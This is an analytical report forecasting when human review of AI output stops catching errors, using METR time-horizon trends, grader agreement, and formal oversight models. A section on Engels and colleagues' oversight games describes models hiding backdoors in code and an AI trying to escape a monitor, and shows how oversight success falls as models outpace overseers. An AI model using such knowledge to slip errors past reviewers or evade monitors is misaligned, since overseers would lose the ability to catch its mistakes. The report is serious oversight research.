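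Long data analyses have the same problem, because a mistake in an early step may not show in the final table. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper linking high government debt to low growth. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce its results, and found out why only after they sent him their spreadsheet. One formula had left out five countries. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported in 2013 that correcting this and some disputed choices of method raised the estimate of average growth in the most indebted countries from −0.1% to 2.2%. Anyone who had the spreadsheet and thought to check that formula could easily have found the mistake, but Herndon checked because he had failed to reproduce the results.

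A research plan is even harder to check, because redoing the planning doesn't show whether the plan will work. The reviewer has to predict how the experiments will turn out, and it may take months to run them and find out.

When a reviewer checks by redoing the work, parity has an exact meaning. Suppose the AI answers a share m of questions correctly, the reviewer working alone answers a share h correctly, and both are right on a share b. Then

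AI right, reviewer wrong = m − b
reviewer right, AI wrong = h − b

If m and h are equal, these two shares are also equal, whatever the value of b. When the AI and the reviewer disagree and one of them is right, it is equally likely to be either. A reviewer who overruled the AI at every disagreement would therefore leave accuracy unchanged when m equals h and reduce it once m exceeds h.

In Microsoft's hard cases, models are well past that point. Out of 100 cases, MAI-DxO would get 83 right and a physician with references 36. Even if all 36 were among the 83, the physician would disagree with at least 47 correct diagnoses. MAI-DxO would make only 17 mistakes, so at most 17 of the physician's 64 disagreements, or 27%, would point to a real error. If the two scores were reversed, at least 73% would. A physician who checked MAI-DxO this way would have high recall but would also flag at least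 57% of its correct diagnoses. On the emergency cases, at most 38% of disagreements would point to a real error.

### What parity says about review

For work that people check by redoing it, the date when a model matches experts is a reasonable estimate of when an individual reviewer's disagreement stops being a good reason to overrule the model. The actual date is probably earlier, because reviewers seldom get as much time as the original task would take. A professional who could match the model's work in 404 minutes may do much worse than the model in 109.

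We can infer much less about when human review will fail from a model matching experts if the work is easier to check than to produce. An expert can confirm a factorisation, run a test that exposes a bug or rely on a machine-checked proof, however much better the model is at producing such work.

Review can also fail long before a model is as accurate as its reviewer. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws* missed more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers on questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. But the online raters in the study by Shi and colleagues, who were about as accurate as Claude Sonnet, were right on 36.7% of the items it got wrong. Two equally accurate judges can therefore each correct some of the other's errors if they have evidence, beyond their disagreement, of which one is right.

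Forecasters should sort tasks by how people check them before using the date when models match experts to estimate when unaided review will stop catching errors. Nobody can yet calculate how far apart those two dates are. It would help to have professionals review GDPval outputs with planted errors under several time limits, because that would measure production and review on the same work.

### When graders disagree

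Studies that compare models with experts provide another clue about human review, because they often report how much the graders agree. In GDPval, two professionals who judged the same pair of outputs agreed about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Disagreement limits how accurate the graders can be. Suppose one output really is better and each grader must pick one. Whenever two graders disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they agree on a share a of pairs,

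average accuracy ≤ (1 + a) ÷ 2

If two graders agree on 71% of pairs, their average accuracy can be at most 85.5%. If their mistakes are independent, their accuracy is about 82%, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. Agreement doesn't set a matching lower limit, because two graders can agree on every pair and be wrong each time, perhaps because the same confident tone misled them both.

Graders' mistakes also limit what a comparison can measure. If graders are right 82% of the time, a model whose work was better in every case would win only about 82% of comparisons. Agreement presumably rises when the gap in quality is large, and GDPval's scores include ties, so 82% isn't a strict limit. But scores above 80% are close enough to it that further gains may depend as much on the graders as on the models.

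Agreement can be much lower for research plans. Anthropic's TASTE test is built from AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair was better and the researchers' mistakes were independent, each researcher would have picked the better one about 62% of the time. Review at that accuracy would offer little protection against flawed plans.

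### Disagreement about taste

Experts may disagree about which output is better without having missed anything. One lawyer might prefer the briefer of two letters to a client and another the warmer one, while both immediately see that a third letter gives the wrong deadline. Over many such comparisons, the lawyers' preferences could match no more often than chance even though both caught nearly every serious error.

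GDPval shows that graders can prefer less accurate work. Claude Opus 4.1 won more comparisons than GPT-5 partly because of its formatting and layout, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A grader who chose the better-looking report may have missed a wrong figure or seen it and thought it minor, and the vote would be the same either way.

One way to tell these apart is to let graders talk. If one points out a mistake that the other had overlooked, the second will usually change the verdict, whereas a preference for short letters should survive the conversation. For TASTE, researchers revised their scores after discussion, and the test's designers kept the scores in which they expressed strong confidence. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion then rose from 53% to 68%, and Anthropic puts it at about 77% for the 92 pairs in the finished test.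 (Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.)

Some of the improvement must come from dropping the closest pairs, but pressure to conform is a poor explanation, since the outside researchers weren't in the room. Part of the original disagreement seems to have come from researchers overlooking things that a colleague could point out. To measure how large that part is, graders could list specific errors separately from their preference, and someone else could confirm each error. A fall in agreement on the confirmed errors from one model generation to the next would be a much better warning that review is failing than a fall in agreement about which output people liked.

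## Trends in the length of tasks models can complete

To predict when review will fail, a forecaster needs a measure of AI progress that has changed steadily enough to extrapolate. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. The time horizon doesn't measure review, so using it for this forecast requires a further assumption about how long people need to check work of a given length.

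### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a particular kind of program, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial simulation run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

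To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it and times them. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. When a task has too few valid successes, METR uses an expert's figure instead. It does this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged 2026 suite (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

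According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have satisfied the scorer without doing the task, and several people check the flagged runs. The measure depends partly on this human review, because any cheating the checkers miss counts as a success and makes the horizon longer.

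For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, log is the natural logarithm, α reflects the model's capability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 0.8, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours and about a 35% chance of completing an 80-hour task.

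The 80% horizon is read off a fitted curve rather than measured separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that two parameters determine the whole curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

A model with a 40-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 40 hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who knew which kinds of task a model always fails could spend more time on those.

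### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the leading models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they expected models to reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress has since been much faster. METR published new results in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 and 2026 results fit that pace, rising from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or about 5.6 doublings, in 20 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. Had horizons kept doubling every seven months,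 they would now be about six hours. At the current pace, they would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, more than a year before the earliest date in the original range.

Forecasters close to the data also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, the leading models had horizons of about 40 hours.

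### Too few long tasks

As models improve, their time horizons reach the length of METR's longest tasks, where it has the fewest. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's post gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates in this range are also sensitive to the statistical modelling. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

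The November update added much longer tasks, although Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. Paying several people to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and some of those people will fail. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), when nobody has completed a task, its creator or an author who knows the task forecasts its length. METR is therefore probably least certain about the lengths of the tasks that matter most for today's models.

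### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and refitted the curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

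This mostly affects estimates for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason to expect the same pattern for longer tasks. If difficulty were nearly flat between, say, 100 and 500 hours, models would cross that range quickly and a forecast based on steady doubling would give too late a date, while a steep rise in difficulty there would make the forecast date too early.

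Another problem is that METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

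The 2.3-fold error amounts to 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the estimated date when review fails by only about four months at the current pace. An error in the growth rate would be more serious because it accumulates. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which would cause such an error. Those people would have finished sooner than the average professional, making the tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

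The data also don't show how the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves that matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Shorter horizons on everyday work

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether models can operate a computer as an office worker would. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, so any 50% horizon would be well under 45 minutes. It completed none of the 17 longest tasks, which take between about three and six hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6 on a machine-learning benchmark, three times METR's estimate for the same model. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 4.8 months.

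The biggest discrepancy concerns work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle employees' own tasks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with what METR's trend would imply. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, but OpenAI's own comparison, described earlier, also showed a gap.

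Part of the reason is probably that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while someone is working. The average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

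If internal horizons grew at the same rate as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean they reached any given length about five doublings, or 18 months, later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October 2026, though four months is a short record. The choice between the two kinds of horizon matters far more than errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks. METR's is the better guide for self-contained programming, while the internal figures are more relevant to research inside a company, which usually depends on context that outsiders lack.

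### From task length to review hours

Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a fraction r of the time a person would need to do it, and that the review budget is B hours per output. Thorough review stops fitting the budget once r × length exceeds B. If the length is now L₀ hours and doubles every d months, then

months left = d × log₂(B ÷ (r × L₀))

The table starts at 40 hours and allows one working day, or 8 hours, for each review. Its last column uses the older, slower trend for comparison.

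| r | Longest task that fits | Months left, doubling every 3.6 | Months left, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 30 hours | None | None |
| 0.1 | 80 hours | 3.6 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 800 hours | 16 | 30 |
| 0.002 | 4,000 hours | 24 | 47 |

The values 0.1 and 0.01 are assumptions. The first row comes from GDPval, the office-work comparison described earlier, in which experts took about 27% as long to assess a model's attempt as to do the task themselves. At that ratio, a 40-hour task would need almost 11 hours of checking, and models would have passed the limit about a month and a half ago. But GDPval's tasks take about seven hours on average, and its graders judged which output was better, so the ratio could be quite different for someone looking for errors in a week's work.

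The last row is based on the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers, who spent about 110 minutes on each paper. If we guess that the research behind a paper took 1,000 hours, r was about 0.002. Those reviewers caught only about 30% of the major errors, so a low r may just mean that people have settled for low recall. The calculation requires the time it takes to reach useful recall, which neither GDPval nor the *BMJ* experiments measured.

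Because the formula uses a logarithm, large changes in the inputs shift the date fairly little. Doubling the review budget delays it by 3.6 months. Increasing the budget tenfold, or checking ten times faster, delays it by a year. Uncertainty about whether r is 0.1 or 0.01 therefore also shifts the date by a year, about three times the effect of the possible error in METR's human times.

The fraction of a task's length needed to check it may also change as tasks get longer. If a 40-hour task takes 4 hours to check and checking time grows in proportion to length, review reaches the 8-hour limit after task length doubles once. If checking time grows only with the square root of length, perhaps because long projects contain a lot of routine work, review reaches the limit after two doublings, or about seven months. Checking time could also grow faster than length, since a longer program has more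 parts that can interact badly.

### Reviewers who know the work

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a capable newcomer. On a small set of METR's programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer about 2 to 8 hours, and the maintainer could redo the whole task within the review budget.

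For code that its reviewers know well, the limit could therefore be much further away than the table suggests. At an r of 0.27 and with the maintainer five times as fast as a contractor, the longest task that fits rises from 30 hours to about 150, which puts the limit nearly seven months away instead of zero. But maintainers have this advantage because they have worked on the code. If AI writes most of a program, fewer people will know it that well, and reviewers will be more like METR's newcomers.

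### Splitting the work among reviewers

An organisation could also assign several people to review one output. Ten reviewers with 8 hours each have 80 hours in total, enough for an 800-hour task when r is 0.1. This works best when the output consists of independent parts, but METR excludes tasks that people could trivially split up. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

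Reviewing a finished output may still be easier to divide among people than producing it, because a program has separate files even if one person had to write them in order. Reviewers who split the work this way are most likely to miss mismatches between parts. If ten people each read a different tenth of a program, and two randomly placed passages contradict each other, there is a 90% chance that no reviewer sees both.

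A fast model can also produce more work than one reviewer can check. If a model works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour task in 8 hours, or three such tasks a day if it runs day and night. At an r of 0.1, checking those three tasks takes 12 hours, which is full-time work for one and a half reviewers. The 8-hour budget in the table is based on having enough reviewers to check every output.

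### Hours are not understanding

The calculation gives only the date when reviewers run out of time. They could become unreliable earlier because they lack the necessary knowledge, and they may catch a smaller share of errors as tasks get longer, even if the review budget grows at the same rate.

The 50% horizon also doesn't measure how visible failures are. Two models could each fail half of all 40-hour tasks, and so have the same horizon, but fail in different ways. One might stop with an error message, which any reviewer would notice, while the other might hand in a polished report with a wrong number in the middle. Reviewers' recall might be close to 100% for the first model and very low for the second.

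METR's tasks are also the kind that least need unaided human review, because each comes with an automatic scorer. Reading and judgement matter most for work that has no scorer, and models still do worse on the judgement tasks that METR has added. The length of such work that models can complete may be growing at a different rate, or people may be handing over long projects well before models can do them reliably. An organisation that asks a model for a 400-hour research project must check 400 hours' worth of work, even if the model's horizon for such projects is only 10 hours.

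## Mathematical models of when oversight fails

Three recent papers model the failure of oversight more formally than the review-hours calculation does. The scarce resource is the overseer's skill in one, examples with known answers in another, and experts' time in the third. Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on human reviewers, so forecasters would need to adapt each one somewhat before using it.

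### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. They rate both players with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

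G and H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings. Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard who is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, one who is 400 behind wins 9%, and one who is 800 behind wins 1%.

Each AI model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues suppose that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with the general rating, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They first tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models' skill followed the predicted pattern, levelling off among those that had found the winning strategy.

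The researchers then used four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. More capable models were better Guards in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code, where the Houdinis improved much faster. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did hardly any better than weaker ones.

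Human reviewers don't improve with each new generation of models, so for them G stays roughly constant and only H rises. If we treat the Guard's chance of winning as recall, H must rise by about 218 points for recall to fall from 60% to 30%, and by about 763 for it to fall from 90% to 10%. Suppose models gained 100 general points a year, an invented rate. If each general point added one point of skill at evading review, recall would fall from 60% to 30% in a little over two years. If it added two, the fall would take about one year. If it added none, as was nearly the case in Debate, recall would not fall at all. This kind of forecast therefore depends heavily on the slope, which nobody has measured against human reviewers.

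### Success at a 400-point gap

The paper's best-known figures come from a more complicated arrangement called nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap in strength between each overseer and the model it oversees, but it also adds opportunities to fail.

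For example, suppose that a Guard is 400 points better at the game than a Houdini of the same general ability, and that both skills rise point for point with general ability. The Guard has to oversee a system 400 points above it in general ability. In a single step the two are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58%.

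Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate of oversight in four games for a 400-point general gap with the best number of steps. The rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Debate's rate as the highest of the four. But a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight, whereas a Guard who played at random would almost never win the other games.

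A lone overseer facing the same gap would do no better than these figures, because the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest success rate. The figures are also extrapolations, because the researchers only tested models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, at most 274 points apart.

### Why people may do better or worse than AI Guards

Every Guard in these experiments was an AI model. Engels and colleagues say the hidden backdoors were "often obvious to humans", so people might have done considerably better at that game.

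The results for Backdoor Code also look less worrying when broken down. A Houdini had to both write a working backdoor and hide it. More capable models wrote more working backdoors (a higher error rate), but Guards caught about the same share of them (similar recall). Guards were also given no clean programs to approve, so a Guard that flagged everything would have caught every backdoor.

A single general rating probably predicts people's performance less well than models'. A cardiologist may be far better than a model at reading a heart trace but far worse at reading code, and anyone's performance depends on how long they have and how tired they are. The general ratings come from votes, so they depend on unaided human judgement. If voters can no longer tell which of two very strong models gave the better answer, the models' ratings will converge even if their abilities don't. Finally, a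 Houdini tries to deceive the Guard, whereas many errors in AI work are ordinary mistakes.

Researchers could fix much of this by giving programmers a mixture of clean and backdoored programs, with a fixed time for each, and repeating the test with each new generation of models. The results would give reviewers a rating and a false-alarm rate, and show how quickly the gap between them and the models grows.

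### How many labelled examples an audit needs

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) considers a different task, measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. To check calibration, an auditor needs labelled examples, which are outputs already known to be right or wrong.

Wang shows that the smallest calibration error an auditor can reliably measure is roughly

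floor = (L × ε ÷ M)^(1/3)

where M is the number of labelled examples, ε is the model's error rate, and L limits how sharply the mismatch between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. Wang counts a measurement as meaningful only if the floor is below the error rate. An estimate that could be off by five percentage points isn't much use for a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. Requiring the floor to be less than ε, and cubing both sides, gives L × ε ÷ M < ε³, or

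M > L ÷ ε²

With L equal to 1, the auditor needs about 100 labelled examples at an error rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1%, and a million at 0.1%.

The other assumption is that errors become rarer as models grow, according to ε = c0 × N^(−α). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, and c0 and α are constants. Substituting this into the previous condition gives M > L × N^(2α) ÷ c0². Rearranged, this sets a limit on the size of model that M examples can audit:

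N* = (c0² × M ÷ L)^(1 ÷ (2α))

Wang illustrates the limit with α = 0.5, c0 = 1, L = 1 and M = 14,000, about the number of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The exponent is then 1, so N* is 14,000 parameters. The text beside the theorem gives N* as about 10 million, but a table in the appendix gives 14,000 for the same case, which matches the formula.

Neither figure is a realistic limit, because the constants imply error rates that are far too low. For Llama-3.1-405B, they imply fewer than two errors per million questions, but Wang measured an error rate of 16% on MMLU, about 100,000 times higher.

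Using the measured error rate is safer than using model size. With 14,000 examples, the condition M > L ÷ ε² holds as long as the error rate is above about 0.8%, or 1% with Wang's estimate of L for this model. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate is far above that limit, and Wang measured its calibration error at 0.118, nearly five times the floor of 0.025. The paper's data therefore don't support its claim that every frontier model is already too large to audit this way, though the limit would matter for a model that got fewer than one question in 100 wrong.

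Auditors can also postpone the problem by choosing which examples to label. Wang proves that the number of labels they need then grows only as 1/ε, so if the error rate falls tenfold, they need ten times as many labels instead of 100 times as many.

### From calibration to recall

Wang's theorem concerns measuring a model's calibration from outputs whose correctness is already known. It doesn't predict what share of the model's errors a reviewer will catch, which could be 10% or 90% whether calibration is easy or impossible to measure.

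Measuring recall also takes more work when errors are rare. To estimate a recall of about 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers need to see how reviewers handle about 96 errors. If 10% of outputs contain an error, researchers have to establish the ground truth for about 960 outputs. At an error rate of 1% they need 9,600 outputs, and at 0.1% they need 96,000. Planting errors avoids this extra work, so measurements of recall will probably rely more on planted errors as models improve.

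Labels might also become easier to get. Someone who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out an answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can tell that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements. Suppose each question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it picks that option on 10% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 30%. This method estimates the error rate without requiring anyone to know all the right answers, but measuring a reviewer's recall still requires knowing which individual outputs are wrong.

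Wang also proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate calibration well without labels, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce identical unlabelled outputs. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the answer was according to the second. On MMLU, a wrong answer scored higher on this measure than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance.

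Gorbett and Jana tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they needed labels to measure how well the signal worked. Researchers could use such a signal to find likely errors and then establish the ground truth for those outputs. But, as with capture–recapture, errors that both the models and people tend to miss would make the resulting estimate of human recall too high.

### When checking costs more than the work

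Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with whether anyone can afford to check AI work. In the simplest version of their model, an employer gives a task to AI when

i ÷ K < w

and can afford to have a person check the result when

w × t ÷ S < B

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, K is the available computing power, w is the cost of human labour, t is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, S is the reviewer's experience, and B is what the employer will pay for checking. The delay t might be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include t in the cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. The verifiable share consists of tasks that meet both conditions.

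As computing power grows, AI becomes cheaper than people at more and more tasks. That alone doesn't make any task harder to check. The checkable share of AI work falls only if the newly automated tasks take longer to reveal their mistakes, or if something else in the second condition changes. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the tasks on which juniors used to learn:

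yearly change in S = junior work + deliberate practice − d × S

where d is the share of experience lost each year. They cite research showing that demand for entry-level workers has declined in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with the first step of this argument but doesn't show that reviewers are getting worse.

This process is probably too slow to determine when review fails. Suppose junior work adds 0.5 units of experience a year and 5% of experience is lost each year, so that S is steady at 10. If AI takes over four fifths of the junior work, S will eventually fall to 2, but it will take about 14 years to get halfway there. Even if people lost 20% of their experience a year, getting halfway would take three and a half years, while the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months. Losing junior training could make it much harder to rebuild human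 review later, but it would hardly change a forecast for the next two years.

The prediction also depends on wages. The core model holds the wage w fixed, so checking becomes more expensive when reviewers are less experienced. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suppose that experts' pay rises more than in proportion to their experience. Replacing experts with novices then makes checking cheaper, so more tasks would count as checkable. That result is hard to believe, and it arises because the model treats a task as either checked or unchecked and ignores errors the reviewer misses.

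### Adding volume to the model

The condition for affordable checking doesn't include the amount of work reviewers receive. Catalini and colleagues address this separately. They argue that organisations will end up checking only a sample, because AI labour grows with computing power and the supply of experts doesn't.

A simple formula captures this. If reviewers have H hours, a proper check takes h hours, the AI produces V outputs and recall is r, then

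share of all errors caught = r × H ÷ (h × V)

as long as there is too little time to check everything. Reviewers with a recall of 0.6 who can check 1,000 of 10,000 outputs catch 6% of the errors, and that share halves each time volume doubles. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that this limit applies even to reviewers who stay motivated, which Bastani and Cachon showed becomes more expensive as AI improves. If an organisation has AI do the checking instead, somebody still has to verify the AI's checks.

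Reviewing a random sample of outputs can show how common errors are, even when the sample is too small to catch most of them. A sample of 1,000 gives nearly the same precision whether the AI produced 10,000 outputs or ten million, provided that reviewers can recognise the errors. An organisation that can no longer review enough outputs to filter out most errors could therefore still use review to decide whether to keep using a model.

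Several developments would undermine the prediction that the checkable share of AI work will shrink. Automatic tests and proof checkers reveal mistakes sooner, and legal liability gives employers a reason to spend more on checking. Simulated practice could replace some junior work as training, although Catalini and colleagues argue that it can only bring people up to the current frontier, because AI could take over any task that someone can simulate perfectly. Using AI to check AI lowers the cost of checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that models with the same blind spots would approve each other's mistakes.

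### What the models measure

The table compares the models on the points that matter for a forecast.

| | Engels and colleagues | Wang | Catalini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Overseer's skill | Labelled examples | Experts' time and experience |
| What fails | Catching a deceptive system | Measuring a model's calibration | Affording to check the work |
| How it fails | Gradually | Gradually, as the number of labels needed rises | Gradually, followed by a delayed shock |
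| Inputs measured | AI models' skill in four games | Models' error rates and calibration on five tests | None |
| Still needed for human review | Reviewers' ratings, and how fast models pull away | Reviewers' recall | Checking times, recall, budgets and loss of experience |

The contest model comes closest to modeling recall, and researchers could measure its missing inputs with a fairly ordinary experiment. The economic model covers more of what happens in a workplace, but its quantities are much harder to observe. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, so there is little evidence for estimating those quantities.

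### Sudden or gradual failure

Recall itself will probably decline gradually. The Elo formula has no sudden drop, and averaging over varied reviewers and tasks would smooth the curve further. Even the "sharp phase transition" that Wang describes in auditing, at the point where a set of labelled examples contains about one error on average, is fairly smooth. The chance that a random sample of 100 outputs contains no errors is 0.6% at an error rate of 5%, 37% at 1%, and 90% at 0.1%.

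The consequences could still arrive suddenly, because people discover missed errors late. If the number of missed errors doubled every six months and each took two years to surface, the errors surfacing today would date from a time when reviewers missed a sixteenth as many as they do now. Catalini and colleagues expect hidden problems to build up until some unusual event exposes many of them at once. They cite Zillow's home-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model had systematically overvalued houses. This example shows that hidden losses can surface abruptly, but it isn't evidence about how fast reviewers get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers may stop scrutinising AI agents' work long before anything visibly goes wrong.

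A small decline can also matter a great deal when people rely on review repeatedly and a single failure is irreversible. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this case. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, there is an even chance of at least one failure after

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounds. With one round a month, that takes nearly six years when p is 1% but less than seven months when p is 10%.

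Review could fail abruptly if the people or systems producing the work respond to how much of it gets checked. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a version of this in science. When the number of claims grows but the capacity to check them doesn't, authors eventually do better by making work look good than by making it right. The paper calls this outcome inevitable only if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of faking good work grow exponentially.

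A simple example shows why the change can be sudden. Suppose careful work takes an author two extra days, careless work always contains an error, and an author who gets caught loses 20 days. Being careful saves time on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. With a recall of 0.6, reviewers must then check more than one paper in six. If growing volume pushes the share they check from 18% to 16%, every author in this position has a reason to become careless at about the same time. Authors with different amounts of time at stake would switch at different points, which would make the change more gradual. Recall could stay at 0.6, so a forecaster who tracked only recall would miss the rise in the error rate before review.

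## Projecting a date, and how far to trust it

Nobody has fitted the mathematical models of oversight to human reviewers, but a forecaster can get a date from a short calculation instead. If recall falls as tasks get longer, and people keep giving AI longer tasks, recall will eventually reach the lowest useful level. The calculated date depends mostly on how fast recall falls with task length, which nobody has measured.

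### Building the forecast

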